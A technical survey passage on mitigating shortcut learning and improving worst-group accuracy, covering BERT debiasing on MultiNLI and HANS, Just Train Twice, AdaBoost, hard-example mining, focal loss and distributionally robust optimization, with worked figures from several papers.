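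The 2,000 examples and three epochs were chosen without looking at HANS. The settings had to produce a biased model that was 60% to 70% accurate on the remaining training data and had a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. Tuning without any examples known to conflict with the shortcut is rare in this field. The accuracy range still reflects a guess about how much of the task the shortcut can solve.

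Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the size of the biased model instead. They train TinyBERT (4 million parameters) on all the training data and combine it with BERT-base (110 million) in a product of experts. TinyBERT reaches 67% on MultiNLI but gets only 0.4% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, so it almost always follows the overlap rule.

Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. Five shared words is a loose test of overlap, so the second figure is weaker evidence that the model had learned the known shortcut.

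### Scores on HANS and MultiNLI

The table compares BERT-base before and after each method. Sanh and colleagues report the two halves of HANS separately, so their scores here are averages of the two.

| Source | Biased model | How it is used | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Overlap features | Reweighting | 84.2% → 83.5% | 62.4% → 69.2% |
| | | Product of experts | 84.2% → 83.0% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
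| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Model without word order | Second round on forgettable examples | 84.4% → 83.1% | 62.9% → 70.5% |
| Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Reweighting | 84.5% → 81.4% | 61.5% → 68.6% |
| | | Product of experts | 84.5% → 80.7% | 61.5% → 68.5% |
| | | Confidence regularization | 84.5% → 83.9% | 61.5% → 67.7% |
| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | Product of experts | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
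| | | Product plus ordinary loss | 84.5% → 83.3% | 62.4% → 67.9% |

Knowing the shortcut in advance brought no clear advantage. The hand-made model gained 5.5 to 6.8 points on HANS, and the others gained 5.5 to 7.6.

He et al. report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, instead of accuracy. Their hypothesis-only model cannot detect overlap, because it never uses the premise. Yet combining it with BERT raised the F1 score on non-entailed pairs with reordered words from 7.8 to 79.8, while using the hand-picked overlap features gave 70.9. Removing the overlap rule may therefore not be the only reason that HANS scores improve, although the overlap features did better on the other two kinds of pairs.

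### What the gains cost

All eight versions in the table lower accuracy on MultiNLI, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. The shortcut is useful on this dataset, and the biased model also solves some examples by legitimate means. The biased models of Utama and colleagues were 56% to 59% accurate even on pairs that word overlap alone could not solve, where random guessing would give 33%. Reweighting and the product both reduce what the main model learns from such examples.

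Utama and colleagues therefore weaken the biased model's influence during training by gradually making its probabilities more even. For the product of experts, this raised MultiNLI accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they let the influence fall to zero by the end of training on duplicate-question detection, the main model went back to using the shortcut.

Leaving out the easy examples altogether works badly. When He and colleagues removed every example that the biased model classified correctly, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to between 51.7% and 65.5%, depending on the biased model. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 68.2% by training on the forgettable examples alone, compared with 79.9% by training on a random set of the same size. Their second round of fine-tuning helps only after BERT has learned the task from the full data.

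The overall HANS score also averages a gain on one half of the test with a loss on the other. With Sanh and colleagues' product of experts, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Some of the improvement may come from predicting entailment less readily rather than from understanding sentence structure better. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already distinguish entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs to some extent, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. After the second round, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best.

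A biased model that is too good can make the main model learn the opposite of the shortcut. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell to 28%. The biased model was confident and correct on most of the training data, so the main model learned mostly from the examples the biased model got wrong.

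Gains on HANS do not always extend to other shortcuts. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues saw no improvement on three other difficult test sets, one of which contains MultiNLI pairs that a model cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. They raised accuracy on that set from 76.5% to 78.0%, but only when they used a hypothesis-only model to find the forgettable examples, which again requires knowing the shortcut. Utama and colleagues did somewhat better on four other inference datasets, where confidence regularization with their automatic biased model gained 1.1 points on average.

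### Variation between runs

HANS scores vary so much between training runs that small differences between methods mean little. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. MultiNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs relying on overlap and the runs that generalize better end up in separate low-loss regions, so the variation is more than small noise around a single solution.

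The debiasing methods do not remove this variation. When Sanh and colleagues added the ordinary loss to the product, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with reordered words averaged 66.0% over six runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The biased models were more stable. Utama and colleagues trained ten with different seeds and samples, and most scored between 61% and 65% on MultiNLI, although one learned nothing and stayed at 33%. Such a failure is easy to spot and to fix by training another model.

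### Larger and newer models

Larger pretrained models do better on HANS even without special training. In experiments by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, a larger version of BERT scored 70.6%, about the same as the smaller version after its second round. A large version of XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 76.1%, and the second round raised its score to 83.1%.

*UNMASK* (2026) again uses BERT-base, with a product of experts and shortcuts the method discovers automatically. HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, averaged over three runs, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The 11-point gain is larger than any in the table above, but the baseline was about ten points lower. The final score is only slightly above that of ordinary BERT-base in the earlier papers.

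Word overlap still affects how newer language models score on tests, but the evidence covers the shortcut itself, not ways to remove it. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to do worse at inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences overlap less. Overlap is also a shortcut in *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, where a simple rule based on overlap and negation scores 71.8%. On questions where overlap cannot help, GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because the shortcut had inflated the weaker models' scores much more.

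## Just Train Twice: retraining on the first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, gives the same extra weight to every training example that a briefly trained ordinary model gets wrong. Most of the methods above instead give each example its own weight, based on the probabilities of a deliberately biased first model. Researchers still used JTT as a baseline in 2026.

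### The algorithm

JTT has two settings of its own, the length $T$ of the first round and the upweight factor $\lambda$. It works as follows:

1. Train an identification model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example $(x_i,y_i)$ with $\hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
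4. Train a final model on this new set with ERM, and discard the identification model.

Repeating an example $\lambda$ times has the same effect on the objective as multiplying its loss by $\lambda$, so the second round minimizes

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $w_i=\lambda$ for examples in the error set and $w_i=1$ for all others.

The final model has the same architecture as the identification model and starts from the same pretrained weights. It takes only the list of errors from the first round. If $\lambda=1$, the second round is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues therefore expect JTT to do at least as well as ERM if the validation set is large enough to identify the best $\lambda$.

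Learning from Failure alternates between updating its two networks, which Liu and colleagues believe makes training unstable. JTT finishes training the first model before it starts the second. It then keeps the error set fixed, because recomputing it often while training the second model lowered accuracy.

### Why the first model must stay imperfect

If the first model fits every training example, the error set is empty and the second round repeats the first. Stopping the first model's training early, penalizing its large parameters heavily, or doing both can prevent this.

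The training accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for ERM on Waterbirds show how much difference this makes. The table below converts them into error counts and adds JTT's identification model for comparison. The counts are calculated from rounded percentages and assume that the worst group in each case is waterbirds on land.

| First model | Accuracy on all training images | Accuracy on waterbirds on land | Errors | Waterbirds on land among the errors |
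|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, trained to the end | 100.0% | 100.0% | almost none | – |
| Strong penalty, not stopped early | 97.6% | 35.7% | about 115 | 36 (31%) |
| JTT: strong penalty, 60 epochs | about 94.6% | 12.5% | about 257 | 49 (19%) |
| Usual penalty, one epoch | 86.2% | 7.1% | about 660 | 52 (8%) |

A model that has learned less misclassifies more of the 56 waterbirds on land, but also more of the other images. Recall rises from 64% to 93% down the last three rows, while precision falls from 31% to 8%. The strong-penalty run used the same penalty and learning rate as JTT's identification model, so stopping after 60 epochs probably explains most of the difference between those two rows, although the batch sizes also differed.

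When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side.

### The chosen settings

| Dataset | Epochs in round one ($T$) | Upweight factor ($\lambda$) | Learning rate | Penalty strength | Maximum epochs in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 0.00001 | 1 | 300 |
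| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 0.00002 | none | 5 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5 |

Sixty epochs on Waterbirds is less training than it seems because the dataset is small. The identification model processes about 288,000 images in that time, counting repeats, compared with about 163,000 in a single epoch of CelebA.

For the two language datasets, the best results came from training the identification model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the final model with AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer. Plain gradient descent made the identification model learn slowly. After two epochs, it was still wrong on roughly 30% of the MultiNLI training pairs, compared with 8.5% for the briefly trained BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues.

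Liu and colleagues picked these values from short lists. They tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds and one or two epochs elsewhere, and upweight factors of 4, 5 and 6 on the language datasets. Several of the chosen values are the highest on their list, so larger ones might have done better. The sample MultiNLI command in their released code uses an upweight factor of 4 instead of the published 6.

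*Just Train Twice* chose all settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that JTT tuned without such labels outperformed ERM only on a simple dataset of handwritten digits.

### Results on the four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, Learning from Failure, group DRO and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fixed fraction of training examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

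| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO (uses group labels in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
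| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that train without group labels, on every dataset. Averaged over the datasets, its worst-group accuracy is 16.2 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy is 4.2 points lower. The largest drop in average accuracy is 7.6 points, on CelebA. Group DRO loses only 2.7 points there and still does better on the worst group, blond men, so a model can improve on that group without losing as much average accuracy as JTT does.

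One way to summarize the table is to ask how much of the distance from ERM to group DRO a method covers. For JTT on Waterbirds, the share is

$$\frac{86.7-72.6}{91.4-72.6}=\frac{14.1}{18.8}=75\%.$$

The same calculation gives 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, for an average of 75%. The average is 34% for Learning from Failure and 21% for CVaR DRO.

Liu and colleagues' abstract on the conference proceedings page still has a different figure, 85%, which does not match the results in the final paper. They gave 73% in their conference talk, based on slightly different results (86.0% on Waterbirds and 72.3% on MultiNLI for JTT, and 59.4% on CivilComments for ERM).

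The 95% on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because group DRO is a weak upper bound there. Its four training groups do not match the 16 used for scoring. Liu and colleagues also left out the correction for group size that the group DRO results on the other three datasets include. They note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

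The 75% share also depends heavily on the ERM baseline of 72.6%. The best-tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds. From that baseline, JTT's 86.7% would cover only about 20% of the distance to group DRO. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training settings.

JTT's lead over Learning from Failure is less secure on CelebA than on Waterbirds or CivilComments. On CelebA it is 3.9 points, or about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. It was 10.5 points in the conference talk, because Learning from Failure's score was then 70.6% instead of 77.2%. The leads on Waterbirds (8.7 points) and CivilComments (10.5 points) are larger and have changed less since the talk.

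The results table has no error bars, but *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% ± 1.0 for JTT on Waterbirds, close to the original 86.7%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its JTT figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from the 2021 paper, so it is not an independent check.

The 2025 paper also lists results for Waterbirds-100%, a version in which every training bird is on its usual background. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 61.3% ± 5.5, compared with 46.4% ± 6.9 for ERM. JTT can therefore bring some improvement even when the training data contain no bias-conflicting examples, but its accuracy was about 25 points lower than on ordinary Waterbirds in the same paper.

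### What the error set contains

All four datasets have group labels, so Liu and colleagues could check which groups the examples in the error set belonged to. The worst group here is the one on which ERM has the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 15.9 |
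| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 8.6 |

The error set has high recall for worst-group examples, at 86.4% on average, but low precision. Even on Waterbirds, four out of five images in the error set are not from the worst group. On MultiNLI, 98 out of 100 pairs in the error set are not from the worst group.

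However, the rest of the error set is far from random. On CelebA, blond women make up about three quarters of it and have an enrichment of 5.4. The identification model misclassifies about half of all blond people, so it is partway towards the model described earlier that uses only gender and calls everyone "not blond". On CivilComments, all eight groups of toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight non-toxic groups have one below 0.1. That error set is close to a list of the toxic comments, with little difference in enrichment between identities.

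Groups on which ERM has lower test accuracy generally have higher enrichment. One exception is in CelebA, where enrichment is 0.32 for non-blond men and only 0.01 for non-blond women, although ERM is more accurate on the men (99.3% compared with 95.1%). A model that relied on gender should misclassify non-blond women as blond more often than it does non-blond men, so the two enrichment figures may have been swapped.

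### Waterbirds, group by group

The Waterbirds figures are enough to work out the size and group makeup of the error set. A recall of 87.5% means the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These make up 19.1% of the set, so it has $49/0.191\approx 257$ images, or 5.4% of the training data. The number of images from any other group is that group's enrichment times its share of the training data times 257. For landbirds on water, this gives $6.97\times 3.84\%\times 257\approx 69$.

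With $\lambda=100$, each image in the error set counts 100 times and every other image counts once. The total weight of the waterbirds on land is $49\times 100+7=4{,}907$, out of about 30,300 for the whole training set. The table shows this calculation for all four groups. The last three columns are calculated from rounded figures, so the counts are approximate and add up to 258 instead of 257.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of weight in round one | Share of weight in round two |
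|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background correctly indicates the class. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being the rarer class. Even so, upweighting the error set raises the two bias-conflicting groups' share of the total weight from 5% to 39%.

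The background also becomes much less useful for predicting the class. On land backgrounds, landbirds originally outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1, but after upweighting, waterbirds have slightly more weight (56% to 44%). On water backgrounds, waterbirds' share of the weight falls from about 85% to 67%. The most accurate classifier that used only the background would now label every bird a waterbird and be wrong on 36% of the weighted data, so training strongly favors using features of the birds themselves.

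Training also takes longer. The method has only two training runs, but one pass through the upweighted data covers about 30,000 images instead of 4,795, so an epoch of the second run takes about six times as long as an ordinary epoch.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the particular images in the error set matter. When they replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the set, accuracy fell to 80.7%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy therefore depends mainly on how many images the error set contains from each group.

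Replacing the bias-aligned images in the error set with random bias-aligned images of any class did more harm, and worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. About 77% of bias-aligned training images are landbirds on land, so this replacement gives most of the extra weight to the group that ERM already classifies best.

### When low precision is good enough

The precision of 19.1% is not far below 25%, the share of the total weight that each of the four groups would have if they were weighted equally. A precision of 100% would be too high. If the error set contained exactly the 56 waterbirds on land, then with $\lambda=100$ this group would have 54% of the total weight, and landbirds on water would have less than 2%. ERM's accuracy on landbirds on water is only 73.3%, almost as low as on waterbirds on land, so landbirds on water would probably become the new worst group.

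Precision also limits what a larger upweight factor can do. Let $\pi$ be a group's share of the training data, $r$ its recall, and $e$ the error set's share of the training data. The group's share of the total weight in round two is

$$\frac{\pi\,\big(1+(\lambda-1)\,r\big)}{1+(\lambda-1)\,e}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches the precision, $\pi r/e$. On Waterbirds, a factor of 100 gives the waterbirds on land 16% of the weight, and no factor could give them more than 19%.

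High recall matters because it gives the network more distinct minority examples to learn from. If the error set contained only five waterbirds on land, a large enough factor could still give them a lot of weight, but the network would see the same five images repeatedly and could memorize them. The error set contains 49 of the 56 in the training data, so the extra weight is spread over nearly all the available variety. This is consistent with the Colored MNIST experiments of Lee, Kim and colleagues, in which more distinct images helped more than frequent repetition.

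Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, concludes from another experiment on Waterbirds that precision matters less than recall. Kumar flags training images for which a fully trained network changes its prediction when the image is blurred, rather than misclassified images. This flags 462 images, including 169 of the 240 bias-conflicting ones, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. JTT's error set, also measured over both bias-conflicting groups together, has a precision of about 46% and a recall of about 49%.

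Kumar then retrained the network, giving equal total weight to flagged landbirds, unflagged landbirds, flagged waterbirds and unflagged waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups had equal weight. The imprecise flags therefore produced more than 80% of the gain from perfect group labels. But this was a single run on one dataset, and Kumar did not vary precision while holding recall fixed, so the experiment supports the conclusion but does not isolate the effect of precision.

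On MultiNLI, the error set's precision is too low. The set contains about 61,000 of the 206,175 training pairs, and 96% of those errors have no negation. Setting $\lambda=6$ raises the share of the total weight on neutral pairs with negation only from 1.0% to 1.7%, and no value of $\lambda$ could raise it above 2.2%. Weighting the six groups equally would give each about 17%.

Upweighting still weakens the shortcut on MultiNLI, because the identification model rarely misclassifies contradictions that contain a negation. The weighted share of contradictions falls from 76% to about 53% among pairs with a negation and rises from 30% to about 36% among pairs without one. A substantial link between negation and contradiction remains, which fits the gain of 4.7 points, the smallest on the four datasets.

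## Boosting, hard-example mining and worst-case loss

JTT lists the first model's mistakes and never updates the list. Several older families of methods also give more weight to difficult examples, but they reselect those examples during training. Boosting does this after every round, while hard-example mining and worst-case training do it after every batch. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of JTT that update the list while training the second model.

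### AdaBoost

Boosting combines many inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. It needs only a *weak learner*, a training procedure whose classifiers do somewhat better than guessing. An earlier boosting algorithm required its user to know in advance how much better they would do. Freund and Schapire (1997) removed that requirement in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* with AdaBoost, which measures each classifier's error and adapts to it.

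AdaBoost starts with equal weights that sum to one. In the notation of Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, where the two classes are $-1$ and $+1$, each round $t$ amounts to the following:

1. Train a weak classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ misclassifies. The sum is its error $\varepsilon_t$.
3. Give $h_t$ a voting weight of $v_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
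4. Divide the weight of every misclassified example by $2\varepsilon_t$ and the weight of every other example by $2(1-\varepsilon_t)$.

After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each new input, and the sign of $\sum_t v_t h_t(x)$ decides the class.

Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 1/10, and AdaBoost's first classifier gets three of them wrong. Its error is 0.3 and its voting weight is $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.42$. AdaBoost then raises the weight of each mistake to $0.1/0.6=1/6$ and lowers the weight of each of the other seven examples to $0.1/1.4=1/14$, so the three mistakes together have half of the total weight. The same happens in every round, so the classifier just trained always has an error of exactly 1/2 on the new weights, the same as random guessing. The next classifier has to use some other pattern to do better.

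The table continues the example for two more rounds, assuming that each new classifier gets three examples wrong that all the others get right.

| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three missed in round 1 | 1/10 | 1/6 | 7/66 |
| Three missed in round 2 | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/6 |
| Three missed in round 3 | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 |
| One never missed | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 |
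| *Error of the round's classifier* | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| *Its voting weight* | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Each classifier alone is right on only seven of the ten examples, but no two are wrong on the same example. Any two of these voting weights add up to more than the third, so the vote is right on all ten.

Freund and Schapire prove that the share of training examples on which the vote is wrong is at most

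$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}.$$

Each factor is below one if the classifier is better than chance, so the bound shrinks with every such round. After the three rounds above it is still 0.52, although the actual error is zero. If every classifier had an error of 0.3, the bound would fall below 0.1 after 27 rounds, which would guarantee no mistakes on ten examples.

### How JTT differs from boosting

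JTT resembles the first two rounds of AdaBoost, but it discards the first classifier. This matters when that classifier has learned a shortcut. On Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would misclassify 240 of the 4,795 training images, so AdaBoost would give it a voting weight of 1.47. A single later classifier could outvote it only if its own error on the reweighted data were below 5%. Otherwise, several later classifiers would have to outvote it together on every waterbird on land.

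AdaBoost and JTT also choose the extra weight differently. After one round of AdaBoost, a misclassified example counts $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as much as a correctly classified one, where $\varepsilon$ is the first model's error rate. The first model is then wrong on 50% of the weighted data, so its predictions are uninformative. Applied to the error sets of Liu and colleagues, this formula would give upweight factors of roughly 18 on Waterbirds, 11 on CelebA, 2.4 on MultiNLI and 8 on CivilComments. They chose 100, 50, 6 and 6, based on worst-group validation accuracy. These factors are well above AdaBoost's on every dataset except CivilComments. With a factor of 100, JTT's first model is wrong on about 85% of the weighted Waterbirds data.

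AdaBoost's guarantee concerns the average error over the training examples, which can be low even if the combined classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong. Enough rounds could reduce the training error to zero in every group, but the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point had a worst-group test accuracy of only 60.0%.

Freund and Schapire also bound the error on new data in terms of the number of rounds and the complexity of the weak classifiers. In early experiments, test error often kept falling, or at least did not rise, after hundreds of rounds. Both results concern average error on data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

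Boosting also needs its classifiers to make mistakes. A large network that fits every training example has zero training error, so its voting weight is infinite and there is nothing to upweight. AdaBoost usually avoids this problem by using simple classifiers, such as a threshold on a single measurement, and JTT avoids it by limiting its first model.

### Hard-example mining

Object detectors find and name the objects in an image, and researchers have long retrained them on their own mistakes. A detector classifies many regions of each image as a kind of object or as background, and nearly all are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background examples for every object in older detectors, and about 70 for every object in newer ones that first narrow down the candidate regions.

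They trace the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Training starts with all the objects and a small random sample of background regions. The detector then runs on a larger collection of images, and every background region it mistakes for an object joins the training set. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, researchers repeat these steps until they reach the best solution for the full dataset. For other models, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, they usually repeat the steps only once, and there is no proof of convergence.

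This one-repetition version is very close to JTT. Both train a model, collect its mistakes, add them to the data and train again. Hard-example mining finds the mistakes among examples that the first model has not yet seen and so cannot have memorized, whereas JTT takes them from the first model's own training data and therefore has to limit how much that model memorizes.

Deep networks made this procedure slow, because the network stands still while it searches hundreds of images for mistakes. Online hard-example mining (OHEM) therefore makes the selection within every batch:

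1. Take two images, which together contain about 4,000 candidate regions.
2. Compute the current network's loss on every region.
3. Where regions overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss.
4. Update the network on the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image, and ignore the others.

On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs for object detection, OHEM raised a medium-sized network's mean average precision by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules. This score combines precision and recall across all object types.

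OHEM also made one of those rules unnecessary, the requirement that objects fill a quarter of each batch. Dropping this quota and sampling regions at random lowered the standard detector's score by about 3 points. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that OHEM doesn't need the quota because if training neglected a class, the loss on that class would rise until its examples entered the batches again. This is the main argument for recomputing which examples are hard, and it assumes that a high current loss reliably identifies what the model has neglected.

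### Focal loss

OHEM ignores easy examples completely. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, keep them but shrink their loss. With $p$ as the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, focal loss is

$$\text{FL}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,\qquad \gamma\ge 0.$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got the best results with $\gamma=2$, which makes the loss 100 times smaller for an example with $p=0.9$ and about 1,000 times smaller at $p=0.968$. For a misclassified example, where $p$ is at most 0.5, the loss shrinks by at most a factor of four.

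Focal loss does roughly the opposite of the generalized cross-entropy that Nam and colleagues use to make a network rely on a shortcut. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an example with $p=0.1$ affects training nine times as strongly as one with $p=0.9$. The ratio is about two under generalized cross-entropy and about 380 under focal loss with $\gamma=2$.

Lin and colleagues applied focal loss to all of the roughly 100,000 candidate regions in each image of COCO, a large detection dataset. Average precision was 34.0, compared with 31.1 for class-weighted cross-entropy. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best of several settings of online hard example mining (OHEM). The exact formula mattered little, since another loss that shrank the contribution of easy examples scored 33.9 with the smaller network.

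Focal loss's weighting by difficulty also replaced much of the class weighting the detector needed. With cross-entropy, the best setting gave object regions three times the weight of background regions. With $\gamma=2$, the best setting gave them a third of the weight of background regions, because the easy background regions no longer dominated the loss.

Both methods address an imbalance between known classes, so these results do not show that either would help a small group that a shortcut misleads. In Waterbirds, the rare combinations are hard at first, so focal loss would emphasize them early in training. But the emphasis disappears as the network memorizes them. Once a waterbird on land reaches $p=0.95$, its loss shrinks to 0.25% of its ordinary value, even if the network has learned nothing that carries over to other waterbirds on land. Lin and colleagues also describe focal loss as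 the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to outliers. Focal loss therefore gives more weight to mislabeled examples as well as informative ones.

### Worst-case loss over unknown groups

Another line of work derives the weights from the goal of protecting every group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, whose developers retrain the model on data from current users. People with a minority accent get worse results, so more of them leave. The next model is then trained on less data from them and works even worse for those who remain.

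In their model of this process, the expected number of users $N_k$ in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$N_k^{(t+1)}=N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

Ordinary training can make this process unstable even if it starts out fair. In one example, a model predicts a single number for everyone in two equally large groups, one with values around $-1$ and the other around $1$. The best prediction on average is 0, which is equally wrong for both groups. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best prediction moves towards it. The other group's loss rises, more of its users leave, and the prediction moves further away from them. Hashimoto and colleagues show that if the share of users who stay falls exponentially with the loss, any small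 imbalance grows in this way. In a simulated classification task, the model was similarly accurate for two groups of 1,000 users at first, but after 500 rounds almost no one from one group remained in the data.

The remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO) without group labels. Group DRO takes the worst case over known groups. Hashimoto and colleagues take it over every reweighting $Q$ of the data distribution $P$ within a certain distance:

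$$R_{\text{DRO}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q:\;D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)],\qquad D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)=\int\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2dP.$$

The chi-square distance $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how uneven the new weights are. The worst case puts more weight on high-loss examples, so a high-loss group gains weight without anyone having to identify it.

For a minority group with share $\pi$ of the data, $R_{\text{DRO}}$ is provably at least as high as the group's average loss if $r=(1/\pi-1)^2$. Minimizing $R_{\text{DRO}}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large. The method requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest group, but doesn't require knowing which groups exist. Controlling every group's loss in each round also keeps the groups from dwindling. In an autocomplete task with crowdworkers, minority users were more satisfied with this method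 than with ordinary training.

The upper bound can be far above the loss of any real group. For a group with a 20% share, the formula gives $r=16$, enough to move all the weight onto the hardest 6% of the data. Those examples may have nothing in common except a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) has the same aim and uses an adversary to set the weights.

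### CVaR DRO

The version that Liu and colleagues compared with JTT minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Instead of limiting how uneven the weights are overall, it limits each weight separately. With weights $q_i$ that sum to one over the $n$ training examples, the objective is

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

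The maximum puts as much weight as possible on the highest losses, so the objective equals the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. With $\alpha=1$, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

Suppose ten examples have losses of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, with the other five at 0.2 each. Their average loss is 0.8. With $\alpha=0.2$, the objective is the average of the two highest losses, 2.5. No group of two or more examples can have a higher average loss. A single example can have a loss of 3.0, so the objective bounds the average loss only for groups that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

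OHEM's selection step does nearly the same thing within a batch, except that it also removes overlapping regions. It trains on the 128 regions with the highest losses out of about 4,000, which corresponds to $\alpha\approx 0.03$. Both methods give all of the weight at that step to the selected examples, whereas JTT's second round still gives every example outside the error set a weight of one.

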